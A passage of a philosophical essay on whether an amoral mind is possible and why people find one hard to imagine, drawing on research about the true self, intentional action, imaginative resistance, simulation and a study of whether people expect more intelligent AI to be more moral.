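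Families of real patients judge in much the same way. Frontotemporal dementia mainly disrupts moral capacities, while Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis affects movement. Of the three groups, relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia report the greatest change in who the patient is deep down. A woman may feel that her husband is still himself if he has forgotten their wedding, but that he is a stranger if he has become callous. Her feeling reflects how she recognises him, and it doesn't show that a mind needs morality, since the callous husband still has a mind.

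This pattern has exceptions. People who score above average for psychopathy do not treat morality as the most important part of someone's identity. Participants also accept that a character's true self is bad if the experimenter says so outright. But they see it as bad less strongly than participants who are told nothing see it as good. When a man approves of same-sex couples but feels repelled by them, many people consider both attitudes part of his true self.

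Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction. People describe it according to their own values, and no behaviour, however vicious, seems to count as evidence against it. This is a good objection to belief in a goodness that can stay hidden forever, but not to belief in an ordinary concern for right and wrong, which we can look for with tests such as the empty wallet.

### Why the good part seems deepest

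*Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, a commentary from the International Cognition & Culture Institute, asks why people give the true self credit when a violent drunk becomes a model citizen. One possible answer is wishful thinking, since it is pleasant to think well of human nature and doing so may make other people easier to trust. But wishful thinking should favour oneself, as it does when people rate their own driving, and studies find that people think about as well of others' true selves as of their own. Wishful thinking is also unlikely to explain why people say that a nation, a rock band or an academic conference keeps more of its identity when it improves than when it gets worse, since most people probably have little need to believe that conferences are good.

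A different explanation is essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Older children, for example, will say that a raccoon is still a raccoon after a doctor has made it look like a skunk. Belief in a true self could be the same tendency applied to people. This would explain why people from different cultures believe in a true self, but not why they think it is good, since an essence can be bad. People who dislike a group readily attribute a bad essence to the group as a whole, though they still tend to attribute a good one to its individual members.

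People may also define some things by their ideal form. We might say that a chemist who fakes his results isn't a true scientist, because a scientist ideally cares about the truth. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may similarly think the purpose of human beings is to be good, though they offer this as a possibility, not a finding.

Asking people about things with a bad purpose could help distinguish these explanations. For example, a gang of extortionists might become gentler every year until they end up repairing the shopkeepers' windows for free. If people see whatever is good about a thing as its essence, they should say that the gang has finally become its true self. If they define things by their ideal form, they should say that it is no longer a proper gang. Essentialism alone doesn't predict either answer.

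A simpler explanation is that most people behave decently most of the time, so cruelty looks like an exception. But this doesn't explain why the misanthropes, who expected bad behaviour, still did not think it came from the true self.

### What the belief may do to moral effort

Stichter (2021), in *The true self as essentially morally good*, points out that people believe in their own deep goodness without the kind of record they would need to claim to be good at tennis. Drawing on research by the psychologist Carol Dweck, he worries about how they respond when they do something wrong. People who think of an ability as fixed tend to find failure threatening, and they try to look able instead of trying to improve. If a woman thinks of her goodness as fixed, lying to a friend may threaten her whole idea of herself.

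She might then remind herself of kind things she has done, or spend Saturday helping at a soup kitchen. The soup kitchen is better because it feeds people. But she may stop going once she feels sure of herself again, and she still hasn't apologised to her friend or asked herself why she lied. Stichter compares her to a basketball player who misses a free throw and then practises a different shot.

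Stichter calls his argument somewhat speculative, and it combines studies of different things without a direct test. People who think their intelligence is fixed see a limit to what they can do, but he notes that a fixed capacity for goodness sets no limit on how well they can behave. He therefore recommends leaving the belief alone and telling people that it takes practice to live up to their better selves. If he is right about the danger, people could gradually stop caring about right and wrong without noticing, because they never based their good opinion of themselves on what they did.

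### Do people expect clever minds to be kind?

People also infer goodness from intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments. They are mainly about what people expect of artificial intelligence, but five also included questions about a human being. The paper reports 3,895 participants in total, although the samples it lists add up to 3,913.

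In Study 1a, 695 people in Britain read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some were told that experts had found Tom or the AI extremely high or very low in intelligence, and then rated how moral they expected Tom or the AI to be. They expected the intelligent ones to be more moral. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in these ratings that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.11). Other participants were told how moral Tom or the AI was and rated intelligence instead. For them, the description of morality accounted for about 15% (partial eta squared = 0.15).

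In Study 1b, participants rated an unintelligent Tom, then rated him again after reading that a pill had made him intelligent "at a super-human level". Others rated the AI before and after reading that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for it. Although the stories mentioned no other change, Tom's average morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the AI's by about 1.1. Myers and Everett suggest that people credit humans with moral feelings that don't depend on intelligence, but think a machine would have to work morality out.

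These first results are not very surprising, because the studies defined morality partly as making good decisions and knowing the right thing to do, and intelligence should help with both. Studies 2a and 2b therefore defined intelligence as instrumental rationality, the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also separated moral competence, such as understanding moral rules and predicting harm, from moral motivation, defined as wanting to help others, avoid harm and be fair. In Study 2a, greater intelligence raised expected competence a lot (0.50) and expected motivation less, but still clearly (0.16). In Study 2b, the pill also raised Tom's expected motivation, and the breakthrough raised the AI's by more. In Study 3, participants said directly that becoming more intelligent would make both Tom and the AI more motivated to be moral.

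Hume's sensible knave is excellent at getting what he wants, but this does not make him care about anyone else. The participants seem to expect otherwise, which also conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Their expectation may still be reasonable, because they knew almost nothing else about Tom and may have thought that a man who is good at achieving his goals would see that helping people would benefit him. Some may also have formed a good general impression of him from one good quality, which psychologists call a halo effect. Myers and Everett reply that the effects were stronger in some conditions than in others, but a halo effect could also vary in strength.

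Participants who expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral did not always expect it to be safer:

| Study | Participants | Expected danger from a more intelligent AI | Expected danger from a more intelligent human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | More | Not asked |
| Pilot B | 374 | Accounts conflict | Not asked |
| Pilot C | 362 | More | Not asked |
| Pilot D | 332 | More | Not asked |
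| 1a | 695 | No change | Less |
| 1b | 739 | No decrease | More |
| 2a | 353 | No change | No change |
| 2b | 362 | Slightly less (weak evidence) | More |
| 3 | 365 | More | More |

Intelligence can make someone seem better able to do harm and less inclined to do it, so the two expectations may partly cancel out.

The experiments used brief descriptions of imaginary agents and mainly British participants. They never described anyone as both brilliant and wicked, so they don't show whether intelligence would still improve such a person's moral ratings. In a 2022 study by Mika Koverola and colleagues, by contrast, participants associated superhuman abilities from brain technology with immorality. Such ratings also don't show whether intelligence actually makes anyone kinder. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they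 attribute this largely to deliberate training.

### The chairman who didn't care

Moral judgement also affects what people think someone intended. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose vice-president says that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 82% said yes. In another version the programme helped the environment, and the chairman cared just as little. Only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

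The chairman is amoral about the environment in both stories, in that he gives its welfare no weight. But when the result is bad, most people treat his indifference as an intention to do harm, so they see him as immoral rather than amoral.

Philosophers disagree about why. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. Others think people say the chairman acted "intentionally" because they want to blame him, and that word is the easiest way to do it. Breaking a rule may also matter more than doing something bad. In a later story by Knobe, a businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change for profit, knowing but not caring that it will violate a law designed to help the government round people up. In another version, the change complies with the law. People were more likely to say that he intentionally violated the law in the first version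 than that he intentionally obeyed it in the second, though they presumably thought it was a good law to break.

People are quick to see bad intentions, which may seem odd if they think everyone is good deep down. Strohminger and colleagues answer that people readily attribute bad motives to a person, but not to his true self. But Chandra Sripada argued in 2010 that readers call the harm intentional because it fits the chairman's deeper attitudes. If he is right, people sometimes see something other than goodness deep down.

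### Victims and culprits

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) proposes a more general link between seeing minds and making moral judgements. It draws on a large survey in which people rated the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and others. The ratings varied along two dimensions: experience (the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pleasure) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People gave moral rights to whatever they thought could feel, and moral responsibility to whatever they thought could plan. A puppy can feel a lot but plan very little, so we protect it from harm and don't hold it responsible for chewing a shoe.

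Gray and colleagues argue that people understand every wrong by fitting it to a pattern in which one mind intends harm and another suffers it. If so, people who have trouble perceiving minds should also judge wrongs unusually. Adults with Asperger's syndrome assigned more blame than usual for accidental harm, and people who described themselves as more psychopathic saw less capacity for feeling in adults, children and animals. The second finding came from questionnaires, and the 2025 review of research on psychopathy and empathy gives it little support.

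Some evidence suggests that people adjust how much of a mind they attribute to others to suit what they have done. In one experiment, participants who had eaten beef jerky attributed less of a mind to cows than participants who had eaten cashews did. In a study of prison staff, executioners were the most likely to see inmates as less than human.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley deny that any psychological feature is common to all moral judgements. People condemn murder, incest, disobedience and disrespect, and some of these acts may have no victim. For example, many people say it would be wrong for two adult siblings to have sex once, in secret, even if neither regretted it. Gray and colleagues answer that people who condemn such acts perceive a victim even when there isn't one, and that different wrongs can share an underlying pattern just as ice and steam are the same substance.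 But if any hint of imagined harm counts as a perceived victim, it is hard to see what would refute their theory. To test it fairly, researchers would have to find people who condemn the siblings and sincerely believe that nobody suffered.

Even if the theory fits only the most common wrongs, it suggests how people would see Oskar, who asked whose turn it was to deal while two men beat a stranger outside the inn. He plans and chooses as well as his neighbours do, so they will hold him responsible for what he does, which they would never do with a puppy. If he later cheats one of them at cards, they will see him as the culprit, and they may be right to blame him. But they will see him that way because he can plan and somebody has suffered, and neither fact shows that he cares about right and wrong.

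## Why does imagining an amoral mind go wrong?

Suppose one of Oskar's neighbours thinks about the man who watched a beating and asked whose turn it was to deal. She might imagine that such a man exists, by picturing him at the window and working out what he would do next. She might imagine being him, watching the beating and feeling nothing. Or she might imagine that it was all right for him to go back to his cards.

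People easily confuse these tasks, although only imagining that such a man exists bears directly on whether an amoral mind is possible. Oskar doesn't think he acted rightly, because he doesn't care whether he did, so his neighbour can imagine him accurately and still condemn him. But much philosophical work on failures of imagination is about trying to imagine that a wrong act is right.

### Giselda and the maple leaf

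In 1757 David Hume noticed that readers forgive old poems for almost any factual mistake or odd custom, such as princesses fetching water from the spring. But if a poet described vicious behaviour without showing disapproval, Hume could not share the poet's feelings: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should". He thought it would take a "very violent effort" to change his long-held moral feelings.

Philosophers now call this difficulty imaginative resistance, a term Richard Moran introduced in 1994. Moran imagined a version of *Macbeth* in which Duncan's murder is unfortunate only because it disturbs Macbeth's sleep. In Kendall Walton's example, a narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers can imagine the killing, but they tend to take the claim that it was right as the narrator's opinion, not as a fact in the story.

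Hume said both that he couldn't share the poet's feelings and that he shouldn't, and later philosophers have disagreed about which matters more. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that we are unwilling to imagine that Giselda was right. She first tried to show that we can imagine even impossible things, with a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. Readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes her explanation, we resist because we carry facts into and out of realistic fiction. We bring what we know of San Francisco's weather to a novel about doctors there, and we may come away knowing more about thyroid disease. When a narrator praises Giselda, we suspect we are supposed to take away this opinion too, and we refuse.

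Walton thinks we cannot imagine that a wrong act is right. Whether an act is wrong depends on what sort of act it is, and he suspects that we can't fully understand what it would be for a wrongful killing to be right if nothing else about it changed. Brian Weatherson developed a similar view in 2004 with a story about Craig, who shoots two people because their argument is holding up traffic. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing. According to Weatherson, an act can be right only in virtue of more basic facts about it. An author can invent those facts but can't also decide what follows from them, and the facts in Craig's story don't make the shooting right.

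Stephen Yablo noticed the same thing with shapes. If a story describes a maple leaf with five points and then calls it oval, readers will balk, even though they have no fear of adopting a bad view. This suggests that inability to imagine what the story says explains at least some cases. But unlike the leaf, Giselda's story is repellent, so unwillingness probably adds to the difficulty.

Even if Walton's view about which acts could be morally right is correct, it gives no reason to doubt that someone could kill without caring whether the killing was right.

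### A mint leaf and a human sacrifice

Some philosophers doubt that imaginative resistance occurs outside the very short stories that other philosophers write as examples. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) tested this in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, using a longer story in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity, and Zeus declares that he acted justly. Among 74 students, those who disagreed more with Zeus found it harder to imagine that the trick was okay (a correlation of 0.39) and harder to accept that it was right in the world of the story (0.50).

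Another 33 students also said how well they knew Greek mythology. Those who knew it better tended to find both tasks easier, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.52. Liao and colleagues think these students expected a god's command to settle what is right in a myth. That explanation is plausible, though correlations from 33 people are imprecise.

In a second experiment, 30 people read two stories in which a mother gives up her baby girl for sacrifice. One was an excerpt from a police drama set in Texas in 2010, in which a preacher says the sacrifice will bring back the light. The other was an Aztec myth in which a high priest says the sacrifice will renew the sun. Participants rated two statements about each mother from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

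| Statement | Police drama | Aztec myth |
|---|---|---|
| She did the right thing | 3.03 | 4.17 |
| She believed she did the right thing | 5.60 | 5.93 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the genre of a story affects what readers will accept as right in it. But the average rating for the myth was barely above the scale's midpoint of 4, and readers disagreed widely. Readers may also have imagined different facts rather than different morals. In a myth, the sacrifice might really renew the sun, in which case the mother has saved everyone. Kathleen Stock makes a similar point about Giselda, whose act would be easier to defend if every girl in her town faced a life of slavery.

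The ratings of what the mothers believed are more useful for thinking about amoral minds. Readers easily attributed to a character a moral opinion they themselves rejected, so they can distinguish what a character thinks is right from what is right. But they were imagining a mother with mistaken moral beliefs rather than an amoral one.

Later work suggests that the difficulty varies a great deal. A 2019 blog post, also called *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that some people who hear about Giselda say they can imagine anything, while others don't want to think about it at all. In 2018 Hanna Kim, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested whether moral claims are especially hard to imagine. They found that whether a claim was evaluative made little difference, and that other features of its content mattered more.

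### Using one's own mind as the model

Imagining being Oskar is a different problem, because his neighbour has only her own mind to do it with. According to one theory, people understand each other by using their own minds in this way all the time, which philosophers call simulation. You pretend to be in someone's situation, let your own mind react, and attribute the reaction to the other person. For example, to predict a chess opponent's move, you imagine sitting on the other side of the board, decide what you would play, and expect your opponent to play that.

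Simulation is convenient because you don't need to know how minds work, as long as yours works like the other person's. But whatever you forget to adjust stays as it is in you. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people who hadn't exercised yet, those who had just finished were more likely to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger, apparently because they were thirsty themselves.

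People have some practice in allowing for thirst, because it comes and goes. A conscience is harder to allow for, because most people have never been without one. When Oskar's neighbour imagines pocketing a lost wallet, she feels a twinge of guilt, and she may conclude that an amoral finder must feel one too and ignore it. Or she may imagine sneering at the twinge to suppress it, because she would have to do that to keep the money. She then imagines the finder as defiant, even though a man with no conscience would feel no guilt to defy.

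The philosopher Adam Morton was sceptical of attempts to imagine another mind, even in ordinary cases. *Imagining Motives* describes a husband who finds his wife with a lover and then damages the lover's car. A judge can easily imagine that he acted from rage, and may be lenient as a result. But the husband may have felt calm or even relieved, and acted out of professional rivalry. Morton suspected that we are wrong about motives much as eyewitnesses are wrong about what they saw, but admitted he had no solid psychological evidence for this.

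### How could anyone do that?

In *Empathy for the devil*, Morton (2011) argues that decency limits the imagination. Decent people don't treat cruel acts as real options, which makes it hard for them to imagine choosing one. They can often say why someone committed a crime, for example that a man poisoned his grandmother for the inheritance. But they can't see how he brought himself to do it, because they imagine having to overcome affection, horror and a lifetime's training.

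Morton recommends looking for an ordinary act in which someone overcame a similar barrier. One of his characters finds excrement so disgusting that she never cleans up after her dog. At a picnic, she wipes what she thinks is chocolate cake off her partner's dress, then realises it wasn't cake. From then on, she imagines her dog's mess is cake and has no trouble picking it up. Her trick is harmless, but it may help us understand how someone could harm people after learning to see them as something else.

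A comparison that seems closer to another person's experience can be less accurate. Morton describes a prison visitor who tries to understand a habitually violent man by remembering a time he himself snapped at a taxi driver. But the visitor regretted his rudeness, while the violent man often flies into a rage and doesn't much regret being like that. Morton calls this kind of mistake pseudo-empathy. The visitor feels that he understands the man, but he has probably misidentified what made the assaults possible.

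Morton's method works for people who had a barrier to overcome, but an amoral person who keeps a wallet had none. A better comparison might be with a man who isn't superstitious and opens an umbrella indoors. If a superstitious friend asks how he brought himself to do it, the friend has misunderstood him, because he had no reluctance to overcome. Most people can recall breaking some rule that meant nothing to them, and an amoral person would presumably feel that way about breaking any moral rule.

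This comparison gives Oskar's neighbour only a partial idea of what it is like to be him. The umbrella's owner still has a conscience about everything else, and it affects how he remembers his past and thinks of himself. But Morton points out that empathy is always partial, since nobody can imagine every detail of another person's situation.

### A life without wanting approval

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes a more specific reason why people can't easily imagine being without a conscience. He describes an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. If I am talking to Zoe and she seems pleased with me, my brain produces a signal that makes me feel good, and if she seems displeased, I feel bad. My brain learns to produce this signal even when Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think.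 I may then feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching.

Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people. For example, he thinks someone saving for a car usually enjoys saving because she is proud of it, even though she may seem to be giving up pleasure now for pleasure later. He compares people who try to imagine life without Approval Reward to the proverbial fish who wonders what water is. When they hear of someone who takes a highly paid job just so they can give the money away, they tend to assume the person really wants the status.

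Byrnes developed the idea to explain a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect powerful future systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while others find this bizarre because people mostly don't behave that way. He thinks the two sides assume different things about whether such systems would have anything like Approval Reward.

Byrnes hypothesizes that Approval Reward comes from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but nobody has confirmed this. Byrnes (2026) still calls the circuit "putative" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He also distinguishes Approval Reward from Sympathy Reward, which makes us feel good when a friend is happy, whether or not the friend is thinking about us.

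Readers of the 2025 post raised several objections. One complained that an idea that can explain saving for a car can explain almost anything, and couldn't see what the idea predicted that other theories did not. Another suggested that people may ask what their community would approve of because it is a sensible shortcut when a decision is too complicated to work out, which would not require a special drive. A third pointed out that people often treat distant strangers as callously as Byrnes says people without Approval Reward would treat everyone.

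The complaint about saving for a car seems the most serious, because a person might just look forward to driving. But even without the brain circuit, people plausibly find it hard to imagine not caring what anyone thinks of them. This would not make every amoral mind hard to imagine, since a person can want approval without caring about right and wrong, as Ruth did for a while after she lost her moral concepts. If sociopaths have very little Approval Reward, as Byrnes thinks, then most people find it hard to imagine a kind of mind that exists.

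### Options that don't come to mind

People may also leave immoral acts out when they think about what someone could do. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, asked people whether various acts were possible. When participants had to answer quickly, they were more likely to call immoral acts impossible than when they had time to think. The same was true of irrational acts, though less so. Participants' judgments of what a person "could" or "might" do followed a similar pattern.

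Fiery Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that when ordinary people call something impossible, they are trying to decide what to do, not to be perfectly accurate, and that ignoring acts they shouldn't do anyway saves time. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, conclude from a review that people by default consider acts that are both likely and generally valuable. For example, a woman late for a train may think of running or calling a taxi but not of stealing a bicycle.

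Young children go further. In studies from 2017 and 2018 by Jonathan Phillips, Paul Bloom and Andrew Shtulman, children aged three to five tended to say that stealing was impossible and would take magic. They said this about as often as they did about breaking a law of physics.

At least one other study has replicated the adult result. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, did so under a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, and found that the effect depended on how immoral the act was. They also expected a wartime setting to change people's answers, since soldiers may kill enemy fighters but not civilians, but the answers did not change as predicted.

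These experiments help to explain why Oskar keeps surprising his neighbours. If his neighbours predict what he will do by considering what he could do, and leave out cruel or dishonest acts without noticing, they will expect him to behave decently each time. Adults mostly corrected themselves when they had time, so the experiments don't show that anyone seriously believes immoral acts are impossible. Phillips also suggested in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017) that people have another way of thinking about possibilities, which they use when they need to consider what others might do to them.

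The weaker effect for irrational acts may partly explain why the finder with no preference for good reasoning is hard to picture. It can't be the main reason, because a weaker effect should make that finder easier to imagine than an amoral one, and he seems harder to imagine.

### From indifference to malice

When people do accept that someone has acted badly, they may overestimate how evil that person is. In *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister described the "myth of pure evil", in which a villain deliberately harms innocent people, mainly because he enjoys it, and has always been like that. Baumeister thought that real violence usually has other motives, such as greed, wounded pride or devotion to a cause, and that only a small minority of violent people enjoy hurting others.

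Victims are especially likely to see malice. In 1990 Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people to write about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. As victims, people often described the other person's actions as senseless or cruel, but as offenders they usually gave reasons for their own and often thought the other person had overreacted. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference can't be due to victims being nicer than offenders. But the study doesn't show which version was more accurate, since offenders have good reason to make excuses.

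Malice is easier to imagine than indifference because it involves a feeling and an aim, and most people have at some time wanted to hurt somebody, whereas indifference is just the absence of a concern. The owner of a lost wallet may therefore imagine that whoever kept it was laughing at her, when the finder was thinking about his rent and hardly thought about her. Readers of Joshua Knobe's story about a chairman who didn't care about the environment seem to have similarly substituted malice for indifference when they said that he harmed it intentionally.

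The villain of the myth is not amoral. If he does wrong because it is wrong, he cares a great deal about morality, and he is the devil whom Kant thought no human being could be. One can reasonably doubt that such villains exist, but it would be a mistake to conclude that amoral people don't exist either, because a man can take a stranger's money without a second thought and without enjoying the stranger's distress.

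### Amoral characters in fiction

Many of the best-known murderers in literature are not amoral, although novelists seem to have little trouble creating amoral people. Macbeth and Raskolnikov, the student who kills a pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment*, both have consciences. Macbeth can't sleep after he murders Duncan, and Raskolnikov falls ill and eventually confesses. Morton says that readers feel something like empathy for them because a skilful author draws attention to the motives that readers share with these characters.

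Tom Ripley, in Patricia Highsmith's *The Talented Mr. Ripley* (1955), is a better candidate. He murders a rich friend and takes over his name and money. He is terrified of the police but feels very little guilt, and many readers hope he gets away with it. He also longs for people to like and admire him, so he has plenty of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. This may be one reason readers can imagine being him.

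In Albert Camus's *The Stranger* (1942), Meursault shoots a man on a beach and later tells a magistrate that he feels more annoyed than sorry. At his trial, the prosecutor stresses that he didn't cry at his mother's funeral and presents him as a monster. In a 1955 preface, Camus defended Meursault as a man who refuses to lie and has a passion for truth. Both the prosecutor and Camus read a moral trait into Meursault's indifference.

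Ordinary readers may do something similar. No story can mention everything, so readers fill the gaps with facts from the real world, such as the weather in San Francisco. Most real people have a conscience, so readers will probably assume a character has one unless the author rules it out. Even then, they may assume he has one because they believe everyone is good deep down.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether readers imagine remorse that a story doesn't mention. Researchers could give people a story about a man who cheats his brother, with no mention of what he feels, and ask a week later whether he hesitated or lay awake afterwards. If many readers remembered a regret that wasn't in the story, fiction would be a poor test of whether people can imagine an amoral mind. But probably not everyone misreads such characters this way, since critics and ordinary readers often describe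 Ripley as a man without a conscience.

### From "hard to imagine" to "impossible"

According to *Imagination* (Kind, 2017), philosophers have often treated imagination as evidence of what is possible, much as perception is evidence of what is actual. If so, failing to imagine something may be evidence that it is impossible. But failing to see a cat is good evidence that there is no cat only if the light is on. Likewise, failing to imagine an amoral mind is good evidence that such a mind is impossible only if we would probably have succeeded had it been possible.

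Suppose Oskar's neighbour starts out thinking it equally likely that an amoral mind is possible and that it is impossible. If it is impossible, assume that she is certain to fail when she tries to imagine being such a person. If it is possible, assume that she still has a 90% chance of failing, because her own conscience gets in the way. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is impossible, given that she fails, is:

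0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Her failure raises the probability only from 50% to about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, but any high figure gives a similar result. Asking everyone else in the village would not help much, because they have consciences too and would fail for the same reason.

It would be more informative to ask people whose consciences differ in strength. If the difficulty comes from the imaginer's own conscience, people with weaker consciences should find an amoral mind easier to imagine. If the idea contains a contradiction, it would still be there for them, although some people might overlook it. Evidence that imaginative resistance varies between people fits the conscience explanation, but most of it is about whether they can imagine that wrong acts are right, not whether they can imagine an amoral mind. Daniel Nolan argued in 2020 that, even if imaginative resistance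 exists, it is not a reliable guide to what is possible.

A failure to imagine something is stronger evidence that it is impossible when we can say exactly what went wrong. Squaring the circle fails because, as Lindemann proved, no series of permitted steps can produce the required length. Our attempt to imagine the finder with no preference for good reasoning also fails at a definite point, because nothing it does all afternoon gives us a reason to say that it wants money rather than gravel. Oskar's neighbour can describe his whole day, from the long way round the icy hill to the last hand of cards, without reaching such a point. She finds it hard to imagine being him because she would have gone outside to help the stranger.
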